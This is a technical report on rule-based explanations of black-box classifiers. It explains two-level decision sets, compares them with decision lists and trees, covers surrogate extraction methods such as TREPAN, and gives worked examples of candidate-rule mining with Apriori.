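# Decision sets as rule-based explanations of black-box classifiers

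## What a two-level decision set is and what it explains

A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules, each of which labels the cases that meet its conditions. A two-level decision set groups these rules under outer conditions that select parts of the data, such as "patients under 50". Machine-learning researchers use both to describe how a black-box classifier labels cases, in terms a doctor or a judge can follow.

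A classifier is a program that takes the recorded features of a case and returns one of a fixed list of labels. For example, a health service might have one that takes a patient's age, sex, medical history and symptoms and returns either "depression" or "healthy". A doctor who has to act on that label may want to know whether the program treats older women the same way as young men, or whether insomnia makes a difference, but often has no direct way to find out. Many classifiers are deep neural networks, and *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that their behaviour comes from complex architectures with millions of learned parameters. Secrecy can also be an obstacle, since many of the models in use are proprietary, as *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) notes. In either case the classifier is a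 black box, which means people can give it inputs and collect its labels but cannot see or make sense of what happens in between.

### Copying the answers of a black box

One response is to build a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates the first. Researchers run patient records through the black box, record the label it returns for each, and fit the simple model to those labels instead of the real diagnoses. *PREF-XAI* (Greco, Karolczak and colleagues, 2026) still works this way. It trains a neural network, replaces the labels in the training data with the network's predictions, and derives if-then rules from the relabelled data. Because rules made this way are fitted to a classifier's predictions instead of to diagnoses, they describe the classifier, including its mistakes, rather than the patients.

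The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases on which the surrogate gives the same label as the black box. If the two agree on 850 patients out of 1,000, fidelity is 85%. Accuracy, by contrast, compares labels with the truth. Craven and Shavlik's 1995 paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* reported both measures for TREPAN, an algorithm that turns neural networks into decision trees (branching sequences of tests). On a set of heart-disease records, the network labeled 84.5% of the test patients correctly. The tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of them and labeled 81.8% correctly. A perfectly faithful surrogate would mislabel every patient the network mislabels, which is what a doctor trying to understand the network would want.

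TREPAN placed no requirements on the network's design or training, because it only queried the network. Measuring fidelity, as *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines it, uses the model's predictions and likewise requires no access to its internals. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model used only queries to write surrogates for clinical risk models, taking a median of 16 minutes per run. The surrogates accounted for about 98% of the variation in the risk models' scores on test inputs, slightly more than a surrogate made by a human analyst. These surrogates imitated numerical scores, which carry more information than bare labels.

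Decision-set methods such as the 2019 one by Lakkaraju and colleagues need only a table of cases and the label that the black box gave each one. They don't need network weights, probabilities or the true diagnoses. The features in the table must mean something to a human reader, as age and insomnia do, because the rules mention them by name. The brightness of a single pixel is not meaningful enough, so for image classifiers the researchers could only suggest extracting interpretable features from the pictures first.

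Explanations also differ in how much of the classifier they describe. A global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over all inputs. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why the program flagged a particular patient, or the predictions for cases close to that one. Greco and colleagues show that rules can provide both kinds of explanation, since a whole set can stand in for the model and the individual rules that match a patient can explain that patient's label.

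Global and local explanations each have a weakness that the outer conditions of a two-level decision set are meant to fix. A global summary can average away real differences between groups. *From Global to Regional Explanations* (2026), a research note from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), gives the example of a bicycle rental model in which demand averaged over all riders may appear to rise at noon, even if some groups follow a different pattern. Local explanations avoid the averaging, but a collection of them may not show where each one applies. In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017) criticized LIME, a well-known method that explains single predictions with small linear models, on this point. LIME can offer a selection of these models as a picture of the whole classifier, but it does not specify which model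 applies to which part of the data. A two-level decision set also describes the whole classifier, and its outer conditions specify which part of the data each group of rules covers.

### From a single test to a nested set of rules

The smallest piece of a decision set is a predicate, a test on one feature. It consists of the feature, an operator and a value, as in "age ≥ 50". Predicates joined by "and" form a conjunction, which a case satisfies only if it passes every test. A rule pairs a conjunction with a label. For example, a rule in *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) assigns "lung cancer" to any patient who has a respiratory illness, smokes and is at least 50.

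A decision set is an unordered collection of such rules, with no "else" between them, so each rule can be read without the others. (The next section compares decision sets with decision lists and decision trees, which arrange their conditions differently.) *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, uses "rule set" for a narrower yes-or-no classifier, which marks a case as positive if at least one rule matches and as negative otherwise. Rules of that kind cannot contradict each other, but those in a decision set can, because each carries its own label. The medical example from 2016 also has a rule that assigns "diabetes" to smokers aged 60 or over whose body-mass index is above a certain level. A 62-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a high enough body-mass index satisfies both rules, which assign conflicting labels.

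A two-level decision set adds one component to each rule. Lakkaraju and colleagues define it as a set of triples

R = {(q₁, s₁, c₁), (q₂, s₂, c₂), …, (q_M, s_M, c_M)}

where M is the number of rules. In each triple, q is a conjunction that marks out a part of the data, and its name is the subspace descriptor (or "neighborhood descriptor" in some of the literature). The second conjunction, s, is the inner condition, and c is the label. Together s and c form a decision logic rule, which describes how the black box labels cases inside the region q. A case satisfies the triple when it meets both q and s. Several triples usually share the same q, and on the page they appear as a block of inner rules under one outer heading.

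The label of a new case x depends on how many triples x satisfies:

- If x satisfies exactly one, it gets that triple's label.
- If x satisfies none, a default function supplies the label.
- If x satisfies more than one, a tie-breaking function chooses.

The definition does not specify either function. In their experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues used as the default the label that the black box gave most often to training cases no rule covered. They broke ties by choosing the competing rule that agreed most often with the black box. The 2016 work, which fitted rules to true outcomes, used the most common label in the training data as the default and broke ties in favor of the rule with the highest F1 score, which combines how often a rule is right with how much of its class it finds.

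An older method adds up the training counts of all the rules that apply. Clark and Boswell, in *Rule Induction with CN2*, attached to each rule the number of training examples it covered in each class. For example, three rules might apply to a large, flightless animal with two legs, feathers and a beak. The first predicts a bird because the animal has two legs and feathers, and this rule covered 13 birds and no elephants in training. The second predicts an elephant because the animal is large and flightless, and it covered 2 birds and 10 elephants. The third, a rule about beaks, covered 20 birds and no elephants. The totals are 35 birds and 10 elephants, so the animal is classified as a bird.

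In the 2016 experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that one of these two fallback procedures decided between 14% and 22% of cases, depending on the dataset. A person who sees only the rules may not be able to work out the label in those cases. Some overlaps are harmless because all the rules that match a case give the same label. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) call this positive overlap, and they call it negative overlap when the matching rules give different labels. Their definition uses a tie-breaking procedure only for negative overlap.

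A plain decision set can express everything a two-level one can, because joining q and s into one conjunction turns each triple into an ordinary rule. With nesting, though, the outer condition appears once instead of at the start of every rule, and a reader interested in one group of patients can go straight to that group's block.

### Reading the depression example

The 2017 paper contains a worked example close to the imaginary health service above. Lakkaraju and colleagues had records from an online health portal covering about 33,000 people, each with the label "depressed" or "healthy", and they used a two-level decision set to approximate a deep neural network on this data. The explanation they printed has seven inner rules, reworded here:

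| Outer condition | Inner condition | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 and male | Past depression; no insomnia; no melancholy | Healthy |
| Under 50 and male | Past depression; insomnia; melancholy; tiredness | Depression |
| 50 or over and not male | Family history of depression; melancholy; tiredness; no insomnia | Depression |
| 50 or over and not male | No family history; no insomnia; no melancholy; no tiredness | Healthy |
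| Default | Past depression; insomnia; no tiredness; no exercise | Depression |
| Default | Weight gain; tiredness; melancholy; no past depression | Depression |
| Default | Family history; insomnia; melancholy; tiredness | Depression |

A reader finds the block for the patient and then looks for a matching row. A 40-year-old man with past depression, insomnia, melancholy and tiredness gets the label "depression". The same man without tiredness matches no row and gets the default label. A 65-year-old woman is certain to get "healthy" from these rules only if she has no family history, insomnia, melancholy or tiredness.

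The format is useful because it lets readers compare blocks. Both rules for younger men test for past depression, while both rules for older women test for family history instead. A doctor might take this as a hint that the network uses different parts of the record for the two groups, and then ask whether it should. It is only a hint, because the rules approximate the network's labels and a different set of rules might approximate them about as well.

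The block headed "Default" is a third group of rules, not the default label. The natural reading is that it applies to women under 50 and men of 50 or over, whom the first two outer conditions leave out. The formal definition has no obvious place for such a block, because a subspace descriptor has to be a single conjunction and describing this group takes two. Under the strict definition, each of the block's three rules would have to appear twice, once per group, which raises the total from seven triples to ten.

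All three rules in this block lead to "depression". A woman of 30 can therefore be labeled "healthy" only if she matches none of them and the default label, which the figure does not include, is "healthy". The only two rules in the example that can overlap are also in this block. A woman of 35 with weight gain, tiredness, melancholy, insomnia and a family history, but no past depression of her own, matches both the weight-gain rule and the family-history rule. Both lead to "depression", so the overlap does not affect her label.

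The printed rules also have large gaps. No rule covers a man under 50 without past depression, or a woman of 50 or over with insomnia. Yet Lakkaraju and colleagues report that their explanations covered 95% to 98% of cases. Unless such patients were very rare in the data, the printed rules are probably a shortened explanation, or a different one from those they measured. They illustrate the format well but are a poor guide to how complete a finished explanation would be.

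### Where the format came from

Unordered rules are much older than the effort to explain black boxes. In the 1980s, CN2 learned ordered lists of rules from examples. Clark and Boswell extended it in 1991 to produce unordered rules as well, so that an expert could check one rule without working through all the rules above it. In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues kept the unordered form in Interpretable Decision Sets (IDS), but chose the rules jointly, using a score that rewarded accuracy and penalised long rules and overlaps. IDS was itself a classifier, trained on true outcomes. BETA (Black Box Explanations through Transparent Approximations), the 2017 method behind the depression example, moved to explaining other classifiers. It introduced the two-level form and fitted it to a black box's labels. MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations) is the fuller 2019 version. It keeps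 BETA's definition and most of its method, puts more emphasis on letting users choose the features that define the subspaces, and adds tests on bail decisions and high-school graduation records. Researchers still build global explanations out of rules, sometimes in other ways. *CFIRE* (2025), for example, starts from local explanations of many single predictions and combines them into one set of rules for the whole black box.

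## Choosing between a decision set, a decision list and a decision tree

Like decision sets, decision lists and decision trees describe a classifier through conditions and labels. They differ from decision sets in how they connect their rules, which affects how long an explanation is and how much of it a person has to read to understand any one part.

### How each form arrives at a label

A decision tree begins with one test, the root. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a label, so every case ends at exactly one leaf. Siala and colleagues treat a tree as a special kind of decision set, with one rule for each path from the root to a leaf. These rules never overlap, and they leave no cases for the default label. But every rule has to include the root's test. If the root tests age, even a rule about smokers for whom age makes no difference must include it. Chiu (2025),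 in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, notes that the same restriction applies within each branch, where every path includes the branch's first test.

A decision list is a series of rules joined by "else". A person reads from the top and stops at the first rule that matches, and a final "else" catches everyone who remains. Lists therefore have no gaps or conflicts either, but each rule depends on the ones above it. In their 2016 paper, Lakkaraju and colleagues print a list learned from medical records that begins like this, in slightly different words:

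1. If the patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is at least 50, then lung cancer.
2. Else if the patient is at risk of depression, then depression.
3. Else if the patient has a body-mass index above a certain level and is at least 60, then diabetes.

The diabetes rule is written with two conditions, but it applies only to patients who match neither of the rules above it. The patient must therefore also not be at risk of depression and not be a smoker of 50 or over with a respiratory illness. Since everyone the rule covers is at least 60, the second of these requirements means that the patient has no respiratory illness or does not smoke. The list continues for three more rules and ends with "else diabetes". A reader has to combine ten tests to work out which patients that last line covers.

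The rules in a decision set have no such hidden conditions, but they can conflict. The 62-year-old smoker in the previous section matched rules for both lung cancer and diabetes. The list labels this patient "lung cancer" without conflict, because that rule comes first. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) treats conflicts as a drawback of rule sets and considers trees more interpretable, because they divide the data and need no voting between rules. That is a good argument for someone who has one patient and wants the label. It is weaker for someone who wants to know what leads to a label of diabetes, because they have to find every diabetes leaf in the tree and read the path to each.

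### An example with three pairs of conditions

Suppose a black box labels a patient "high risk" if A and B are both true, or C and D, or E and F, and "low risk" otherwise. A decision set can describe this with three rules, one for each pair, and "low risk" as the default label.

A tree can test the pairs in turn, starting with A and, if A is true, going on to B. If both are true, the patient is at high risk. Otherwise the tree moves on to C and D, which patients can reach in two ways, either because A was false or because A was true and B was false. Branches cannot merge, so the tests for C and D appear twice, and those for E and F appear four times. This gives 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 high-risk leaves and 8 low-risk leaves, 15 in total. Each extra pair doubles the number of leaves and adds one, so a tree of this kind for k pairs has 2^(k+1) − 1 leaves.

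Reordering the tests cannot avoid this growth, because any tree that tests one condition at a time needs at least 2^k low-risk leaves. There are 2^k possible patients for whom exactly one condition in each pair is true, and all of them are at low risk. Any two of them differ in some pair, where the first has A but not B and the second has B but not A. If both reached the same leaf, the path to it could not include a test of A or B, since either test would have separated them. A patient who matches the first except that B is also true would then follow the same path and be wrongly labelled "low risk", even though A and B are both true. So no two of the 2^k patients can share a leaf.

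The decision set is so much shorter partly because its default label covers everyone at low risk. If a doctor wants rules that state who is at low risk, each rule has to name a false condition from every pair, as in "not A, not C and not E", and there are eight such rules. The argument about leaves also applies to rules, since a rule that covered two of those 2^k patients would also cover someone at high risk. So describing the low-risk group explicitly also takes at least 2^k rules.

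The rest of the saving comes from allowing rules to overlap. The six conditions can be true or false in 64 combinations, of which 37 are high-risk, and 10 of those 37 match more than one rule. The overlaps do no harm here because the rules all give the same label. To avoid overlaps, the tree splits the rule "C and D" into "not A, C and D" and "A, not B, C and D", and splits "E and F" into four rules.

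| Form | Three pairs | Ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision set, low risk by default | 3 rules and a default | 10 rules and a default |
| Decision list | 3 rules and an "else" | 10 rules and an "else" |
| Decision set with rules for both labels | 11 rules | 1,034 rules |
| Tree that tests the pairs in turn | 15 leaves | 2,047 leaves |

The decision list does just as well as the set, so the example is evidence only against trees. The example also suits rules unusually well. *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas* (2023) gives the condition "at least three of these five are true". The shortest decision set for that condition has ten rules and a default, and the smallest tree has 20 leaves, so both are poor ways to express something so simple.

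### What the forms can express, and how briefly

Lakkaraju and colleagues wrote in 2016 that decision sets, lists and trees have equal expressive power, and in 2017 they repeated this for two-level decision sets. This is true if length is unlimited. Each path of a tree can become a rule in a set. A list becomes a set when each rule states the implicit condition that no earlier rule applied, with rules split where necessary. A set without conflicts becomes a list with its rules in any order and the default last, and a tree can reproduce a set or a list by testing every condition. The 2016 paper adds that the pool of candidate rules must be comprehensive enough.

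An explanation has to be short enough for someone to read, though. *Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas* (Rossman, 2020) gives a general ordering by length for yes-or-no labels. The shortest list is never longer than the shortest set of rules for one label plus a default. That set is never longer than a set with explicit rules for both labels, apart from trivial cases where everyone gets the same label. A tree has at least as many leaves as the shortest set for both labels has rules. The table above is an example of this ordering.

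Limits on tree depth have a similar effect. Chiu gives two rules of three conditions each, "not Z, Y and X" and "not Z, Y and W". The rules share two conditions, and a tree needs four levels of tests to cover both rules. Raising the depth limit to four to allow this tree also allows trees with 16 leaves. If half of those leaves are positive, the tree is equivalent to eight rules with four conditions each. A limit on the number and length of rules can exclude such trees while still allowing the two short rules.

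Lists can also be far shorter than sets. Suppose the black box from the three-pair example treats new patients as described but reverses the labels for returning patients, so that A and B together mean low risk. A list can start with three high-risk rules for new patients and a fourth rule that labels all other new patients "low risk". Three low-risk rules and "else high risk" then cover returning patients, for a total of seven rules and an "else". A decision set without conflicts needs at least 11 rules, because its default label can only help with one of the two groups. With ten pairs, the list has 21 rules and the set has at least 1,034.

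The set could be as short as the list if its rules were allowed to conflict and a fixed ranking decided which rule applies. But a ranking puts the rules in order, so the set would effectively be a decision list. The tie-breaking methods that Lakkaraju and colleagues used, which pick the rule with the best score, are rankings of this kind. When a case matches conflicting rules, a reader needs the ranking to know which one applies and can't interpret each rule on its own.

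### Why a two-level set is not a small tree

The root of a decision tree sends every case down exactly one branch, but the outer conditions of a two-level decision set can overlap or leave some cases uncovered. If one block is for smokers and another is for men under 50, a 40-year-old man who smokes belongs to both, and a 60-year-old woman who doesn't smoke belongs to neither. A tree would have to separate all the combinations of outer conditions, and five conditions can divide the data into as many as 32 regions.

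Lakkaraju and colleagues' 2017 definition of their decision sets allows overlap, although they described the sets as covering non-overlapping parts of the data. Their method penalises overlap but does not rule it out. The penalty counts only cases that satisfy both the outer and inner conditions of two rules, so two blocks can share many patients without penalty if their inner rules pick out different ones. The blocks also don't have to cover everybody, and the two named groups in the depression example did not.

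Six rules, in two blocks of three, could describe the black box that reverses its behaviour for returning patients if each block had its own default label. The two groups need opposite defaults. The definition by Lakkaraju and colleagues leaves room for a default that depends on the block, but they used a single default for all uncovered cases. With a single default, one of the blocks would have to spell out its eight remaining rules.

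### Extracting a tree from a black box

Algorithms that learn trees from data tend to run short of cases, since each test divides up the cases that reached it, and tests near the bottom may be based on only a handful. When the tree is meant to explain a black box, the algorithm can make up as many new cases as it needs and use the black box to label them. Craven and Shavlik built TREPAN on this idea.

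TREPAN first asks the neural network to label its own training cases. It then grows the tree at whichever leaf offers the most room for improvement, which it measures as

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is how often the leaf's label matches the network's. A leaf with a reach of 20% and a fidelity of 70% scores 0.06. It gets priority over a leaf with a reach of 5% and a fidelity of 50%, which scores 0.025. To choose a test for the leaf, TREPAN makes up extra cases that satisfy all the tests on the path so far, until it has at least 1,000 to work with. It stops splitting a leaf once it is confident that the network gives nearly all cases there the same label. In the experiments it also stopped when the tree had 15 tests.

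TREPAN's tests can take the form "at least m of these n conditions are true". It finds the best single condition and then tries adding others to it. "At least 2 of A and B" means that both are true, so a TREPAN tree can describe the three-pair example with three tests and four leaves. The proof above assumed one condition per test, so it doesn't apply to this tree. "At least three of five" takes a single test. Each test is harder to read, however, so Craven and Shavlik also counted the conditions inside the tests. On a task about recognising the protein-coding parts of DNA, the TREPAN tree had 10 tests with 36 conditions in total, while C4.5, a standard tree algorithm trained directly on the data, needed 155 single-condition tests. The TREPAN tree was also slightly more accurate, at 91.4% against 90.3%. Fidelity on the paper's four datasets ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%.

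TREPAN draws the value of each feature separately, so its made-up patients may combine values that rarely occur together. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, instead fit a mixture of bell curves to the training data. Each component of the mixture describes a cluster of similar cases, which preserves some of the links between features. Their algorithm then samples new cases directly from the region that a leaf covers, has the black box f label them, and chooses the test that most reduces the impurity of the labels. For a region C, the impurity is

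H(C) = (1 − Σ_y Pr[f(x) = y | C]²) · Pr[C]

The sum runs over the possible labels y, and Pr[C] is the probability that a case falls in the region. Impurity is zero if the black box gives every case in the region the same label. For example, a region with 40% of all cases and an even split between two labels has an impurity of (1 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.2. A test that separates the two labels perfectly reduces the impurity to zero.

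Bastani and colleagues proved that, with enough samples, the tree will almost always agree with the one this step-by-step method would build if it knew the probabilities exactly. This does not guarantee that the tree is close to the black box, or that no other tree of the same size would be more faithful. In their experiments, their trees matched the black box better than those of CART, another standard algorithm, on every problem they tried. For a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) trained on wine data, their tree's agreement score was 0.938, compared with 0.890 for CART's.

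They also trained random forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included the time until it returned, a feature that gives the answer away. This feature appeared in all ten trees they extracted from these forests and was the root of six. A doctor who saw one of these trees would have a good chance of noticing the problem.

The exact position of a test in an extracted tree means less. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, a longer version of the paper, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) repeatedly extracted trees from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. Even with 20,000 samples, only 67% of the tests in corresponding positions were the same from one run to the next. With an older method, which discards any made-up case that does not reach the right leaf, 25% were the same.

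Sampling is unnecessary if the model is a forest and its internals are available. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to compile a forest into the smallest single tree with perfect fidelity, meaning that it gives the same answer as the forest for every possible input. As the three-pair example shows, even the smallest tree may be too large to read.

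### Comparisons of trees and rules as surrogates

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 ways of explaining random forests on 67 datasets. On the 39 datasets with class labels, inTrees, which produces a decision list, had the best average rank for agreement with the forest. CTree and OC-CART, which each fit a single tree to the forest's labels, came next. inTrees did best on the smallest datasets and on those with the most features, CTree on those with the fewest features, and OC-CART on the largest.

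inTrees takes its rules from the trees inside the forest, so it could not explain a true black box, whereas CTree and OC-CART needed only the forest's labels. The comparison is therefore not purely between lists and trees. It also kept the explanations small by requiring each leaf to contain at least 10% of the training cases, which limits a tree to ten leaves, and by setting a similar limit for the lists. None of the methods that ran on the class-label datasets produced a plain decision set. The closest was RuleFit, which adds up weighted rules.

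Two other results seem to favour rules. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), rule sets predicted outcomes better than compact tree-based models of the same size on four datasets, and the paper attributes this to the freer structure of rule sets. But the rule sets were extracted from a large ensemble, while the competing models learned directly from the data, so some of the advantage may come from the ensemble. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) reports that its learned rules were fewer and shorter than the branches of decision trees trained on the same data. But this count includes the branches for every label, which puts trees at a disadvantage against any rule model that leaves one label to a default.

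Bastani and colleagues found the opposite in 2017. Their trees were considerably more faithful than rule lists and decision sets. However, the decision-set program from 2016 could not handle the 384 features of the diabetes data. On the other task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the rule methods needed the numbers split into ranges, which gave them 28 inputs where the tree had four. Bastani and colleagues think this explains the especially large gap on that task.

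*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) shows how much a comparison of lists and trees can depend on the set-up. It studies simple models that label some cases and leave the rest to a black box. An earlier comparison had favoured lists over trees, but it tested only one setting for each method, and the methods covered different shares of the data. The 2026 paper compared them at equal coverage over the full range and found no evidence of a difference. On current evidence, fidelity is not a strong reason to prefer one form, so it makes more sense to choose by what the reader wants to do.

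### Which form to use

A tree is the best choice when every case must have exactly one label and one path to it. It is also useful for questions about cases with missing information. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) answers such questions by turning each path of a tree into a set of constraints. In one example, a small tree predicts whether a cup of water is liquid from the room temperature and the warmth added by a heater. If the room is at −10 °C and the heater setting is unknown, the tool can derive that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. For a surrogate tree, fidelity to the black box limits how accurate such answers are. A path can also contain tests that don't affect the label. In the three-pair example, a patient with E and F is at high risk whatever A and C are, but the tree tests A and C first.

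Decision lists work well when the labels have a natural order of priority, for instance when staff should check for emergencies first, or when a general rule has a few exceptions. They should be short, because when there are many labels, the rules for the later ones describe only the cases that earlier rules didn't match. Experiments discussed in a later section suggest that readers often overlook these unstated conditions.

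A decision set is better for finding out what leads to a particular label, especially if there are several independent routes to it. The default should be a label that the reader has few questions about, because the rules will give little information about it. Checking for conflicts is also worthwhile, since Siala and colleagues found that widely used rule-learning tools produce sets with conflicting rules or unnecessary conditions. If no rules conflict, any rule that matches a patient is enough to guarantee the label. Otherwise it can be hard to find a smallest group of facts about the patient that guarantees it. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) proves that no efficient method can do this for every decision list unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, and adds that removing the order does not make the problem easier.

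The two-level form is for readers who want to compare groups they already have in mind, such as younger men and older women. The diabetes forest that Bastani and colleagues studied shows why such comparisons can matter. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest associated several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, with low risk. A physician suggested that patients with these diagnoses had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on preventing diabetes. The pattern appeared only within that group, and none of the diagnoses were among the forest's 40 most influential features overall.

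## Collecting the model's answers and generating candidate rules

The decision-set algorithms in this report choose their rules from a list of candidates, so a rule missing from the list cannot appear in the explanation. The list must first be prepared from a table of cases and the labels the black box gives them.

### From records to a relabelled table

The cases are usually existing records, often the black box's own training data. They should resemble the people the reader wants to know about, because the algorithm measures coverage and fidelity on them. Some records must be held out of the fitting. For example, Verma and Gupta (2021), in *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations*, fitted rules to 60% of each dataset, tuned the settings on 20% and measured fidelity on the remaining 20%.

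The black box's answers then replace the true labels. In 2019, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this substitution to turn two ordinary classifiers, IDS and Bayesian Decision Lists, into explanation methods for comparison with MUSE. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that exact methods for finding optimal trees, lists and decision sets could be turned into explanation methods the same way.

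Relabelling only changes the rows where the black box is wrong, so it makes little difference to overall fidelity if the black box is accurate. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explained text classifiers that were 85.5% to 98% accurate, using scorecards that add up the weights of 16 yes-or-no variables. Average fidelity was 88.8% with weights fitted to the classifiers' answers and 88.7% with weights fitted to the true labels. On the 281 test texts that the classifiers got wrong, the scorecards reproduced 66.2% of the classifiers' answers with relabelling and 63.7% without it. Both versions used variables chosen using the classifiers' answers, so the comparison may understate the benefit of relabelling.

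### Turning numbers into predicates

Apriori, the usual algorithm for finding candidates, works with predicates, which are tests that are either true or false, so a number such as age has to be converted into a set of them. In *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, Moradi and Samwald (2020) do this with ranges that the user chooses. In their example from income data, the ranges for weekly working hours include 31–45, 46–60 and 61–75, so someone who works 60 hours satisfies the predicate "46 to 60 hours".

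The cut points limit what a rule can express. If the black box predicts a high income for anyone who works more than 50 hours, no rule made from these ranges can reproduce that boundary. Entropy-based binning, which Verma and Gupta used, instead chooses cut points that make the labels within each range as uniform as possible. When the rules are meant to explain a black box, those labels should be the black box's answers.

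Querying can also locate a boundary directly. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, added an artificial jump in risk to eight stroke models, at a random value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke. The language model GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the jump in all 24 runs, to within 10% of the feature's range. But it reported 921 jumps over the whole study, and 543 failed a check on their size and direction, so someone still has to decide which jumps to turn into predicates. Most of the failures were small steps in tree-based models, whose predictions always change in steps.

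### Finding frequent conjunctions with Apriori

Apriori finds every conjunction that fits at least a chosen number or share of the cases, called the support threshold. Adding a test to a conjunction can never make it fit more cases. So if too few patients have gained weight to meet the threshold, Apriori can skip every longer conjunction that includes weight gain, such as one that tests for both weight gain and poor sleep.

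Here is a made-up table of ten patients. It lists only the features that are present, but a real run would also include predicates for absent features, such as "no insomnia".

| Patient | Features | Black box's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insomnia, tiredness, melancholy | Depression |
| 2 | Insomnia, tiredness, melancholy, smoker | Depression |
| 3 | Insomnia, tiredness, melancholy | Depression |
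| 4 | Insomnia, tiredness | Healthy |
| 5 | Insomnia, melancholy, smoker | Healthy |
| 6 | Tiredness, smoker | Healthy |
| 7 | Smoker, weight gain | Depression |
| 8 | Insomnia, smoker | Healthy |
| 9 | Melancholy, weight gain | Depression |
| 10 | Tiredness | Healthy |

With a threshold of three patients, Apriori proceeds as follows:

1. It counts single features. Insomnia and tiredness each fit six patients, and melancholy and smoking each fit five. Weight gain fits only two, so Apriori drops it.
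2. It counts the six pairs of the remaining features. Insomnia with tiredness fits four patients, insomnia with melancholy four, insomnia with smoking three, and tiredness with melancholy three. The other two pairs fit only two patients each and drop out.
3. It considers a triple only if every pair inside it has survived. Insomnia, tiredness and melancholy is the only such triple, and it fits three patients.
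4. It stops, because no set of four features can qualify.

Apriori found nine conjunctions by counting 12 of the 31 possible ones, ignoring the labels. Pairing each conjunction with each of the two labels gives 18 candidate rules for a plain decision set. One rule labels the three patients with insomnia, tiredness and melancholy "depression", which is correct for all of them. Another labels the same patients "healthy", which is always wrong, so the selection step should reject it.

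The black box gave both patients with weight gain the label "depression", but no candidate includes weight gain. The only remaining conjunction that covers patient 7 is "smoker", and a rule that labels smokers "depression" would be wrong about three of the five.

### What a 1% threshold hides

Lakkaraju and colleagues set the threshold at 1% of the data in both 2016 and 2019. With about 33,000 depression records, a conjunction must match at least 330 people to become a candidate. Suppose 300 patients take a rare drug and the black box labels all of them "depression". No candidate can include taking the drug as a condition. Even if the explanation gets all 300 wrong, its fidelity falls by only 0.9 percentage points, which is easy to miss in the overall score.

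In a two-level decision set, the threshold applies to the outer and inner conditions separately, so a triple can describe a group of fewer than 330 people if its two conditions are each common enough. For example, two unrelated conditions that each fit 1,000 of the 33,000 people will both hold for about 30. The rare drug is still excluded, because any condition that mentions it falls below the threshold.

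Rare labels are also a problem. If the black box gives a label to only 100 of the 33,000 people, any rule for that label in a plain decision set covers at least 330 people and is wrong about at least 230 of them. In one experiment, Verma and Gupta applied the threshold within each label instead. A condition that holds for two of those 100 people would then pass, so coincidental patterns could easily become candidate rules.

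Moradi and Samwald argue that selecting frequent conjunctions misses rare patterns that predict a label well, so they select by confidence, the share of matching cases that received a given label. In the table above, a minimum confidence of 70% for "depression" would keep weight gain, which is right in both of its cases. But their method also requires each part of a conjunction to reach the minimum on its own. It would drop "tiredness and melancholy" because only half of the tired patients have that label, even though the conjunction is right about all three patients it fits. Without a minimum count, a word that occurs in a single text also has a confidence of 100% for that text's label.

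A lower support threshold does not always give a better explanation. Verma and Gupta built sets of 20 rules from the conditions found at thresholds of 1% and 5% on ten datasets. The 1% threshold gave higher fidelity on six datasets and lower fidelity on four. Conditions taken from local explanations, which a later section covers, gave higher fidelity than both thresholds on nine datasets, though by less than 0.1 percentage points on three of them.

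### How quickly the candidates multiply

The threshold alone may not keep the list short. With 20 unrelated yes-or-no features, each true for half the people, a conjunction of six tests fits about 1.6% of people and passes a 1% threshold. About 3.1 million conjunctions of up to six tests would qualify. Limiting conjunctions to three tests reduces the number to 9,920.

MUSE uses the same Apriori output for the outer and inner conditions unless the user asks for particular features. If Apriori returns 1,000 conjunctions and there are two labels, the number of candidate triples is

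1,000 × 1,000 × 2 = 2,000,000

A plain decision set would have only 2,000 candidate rules, compared with two million triples here. Many of the triples are useless because they combine conditions such as "under 50" and "50 or over" and cover nobody, or because they repeat another triple with the outer and inner conditions swapped, as nearly half do. Even so, there are about 4 × 10¹⁰⁷ ways to choose 20 triples from the two million, so no algorithm can try them all. If a user only wants to compare groups by smoking and exercise, these two yes-or-no features give at most eight outer conditions, and therefore at most 16,000 triples.

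### Existing records or newly generated inputs

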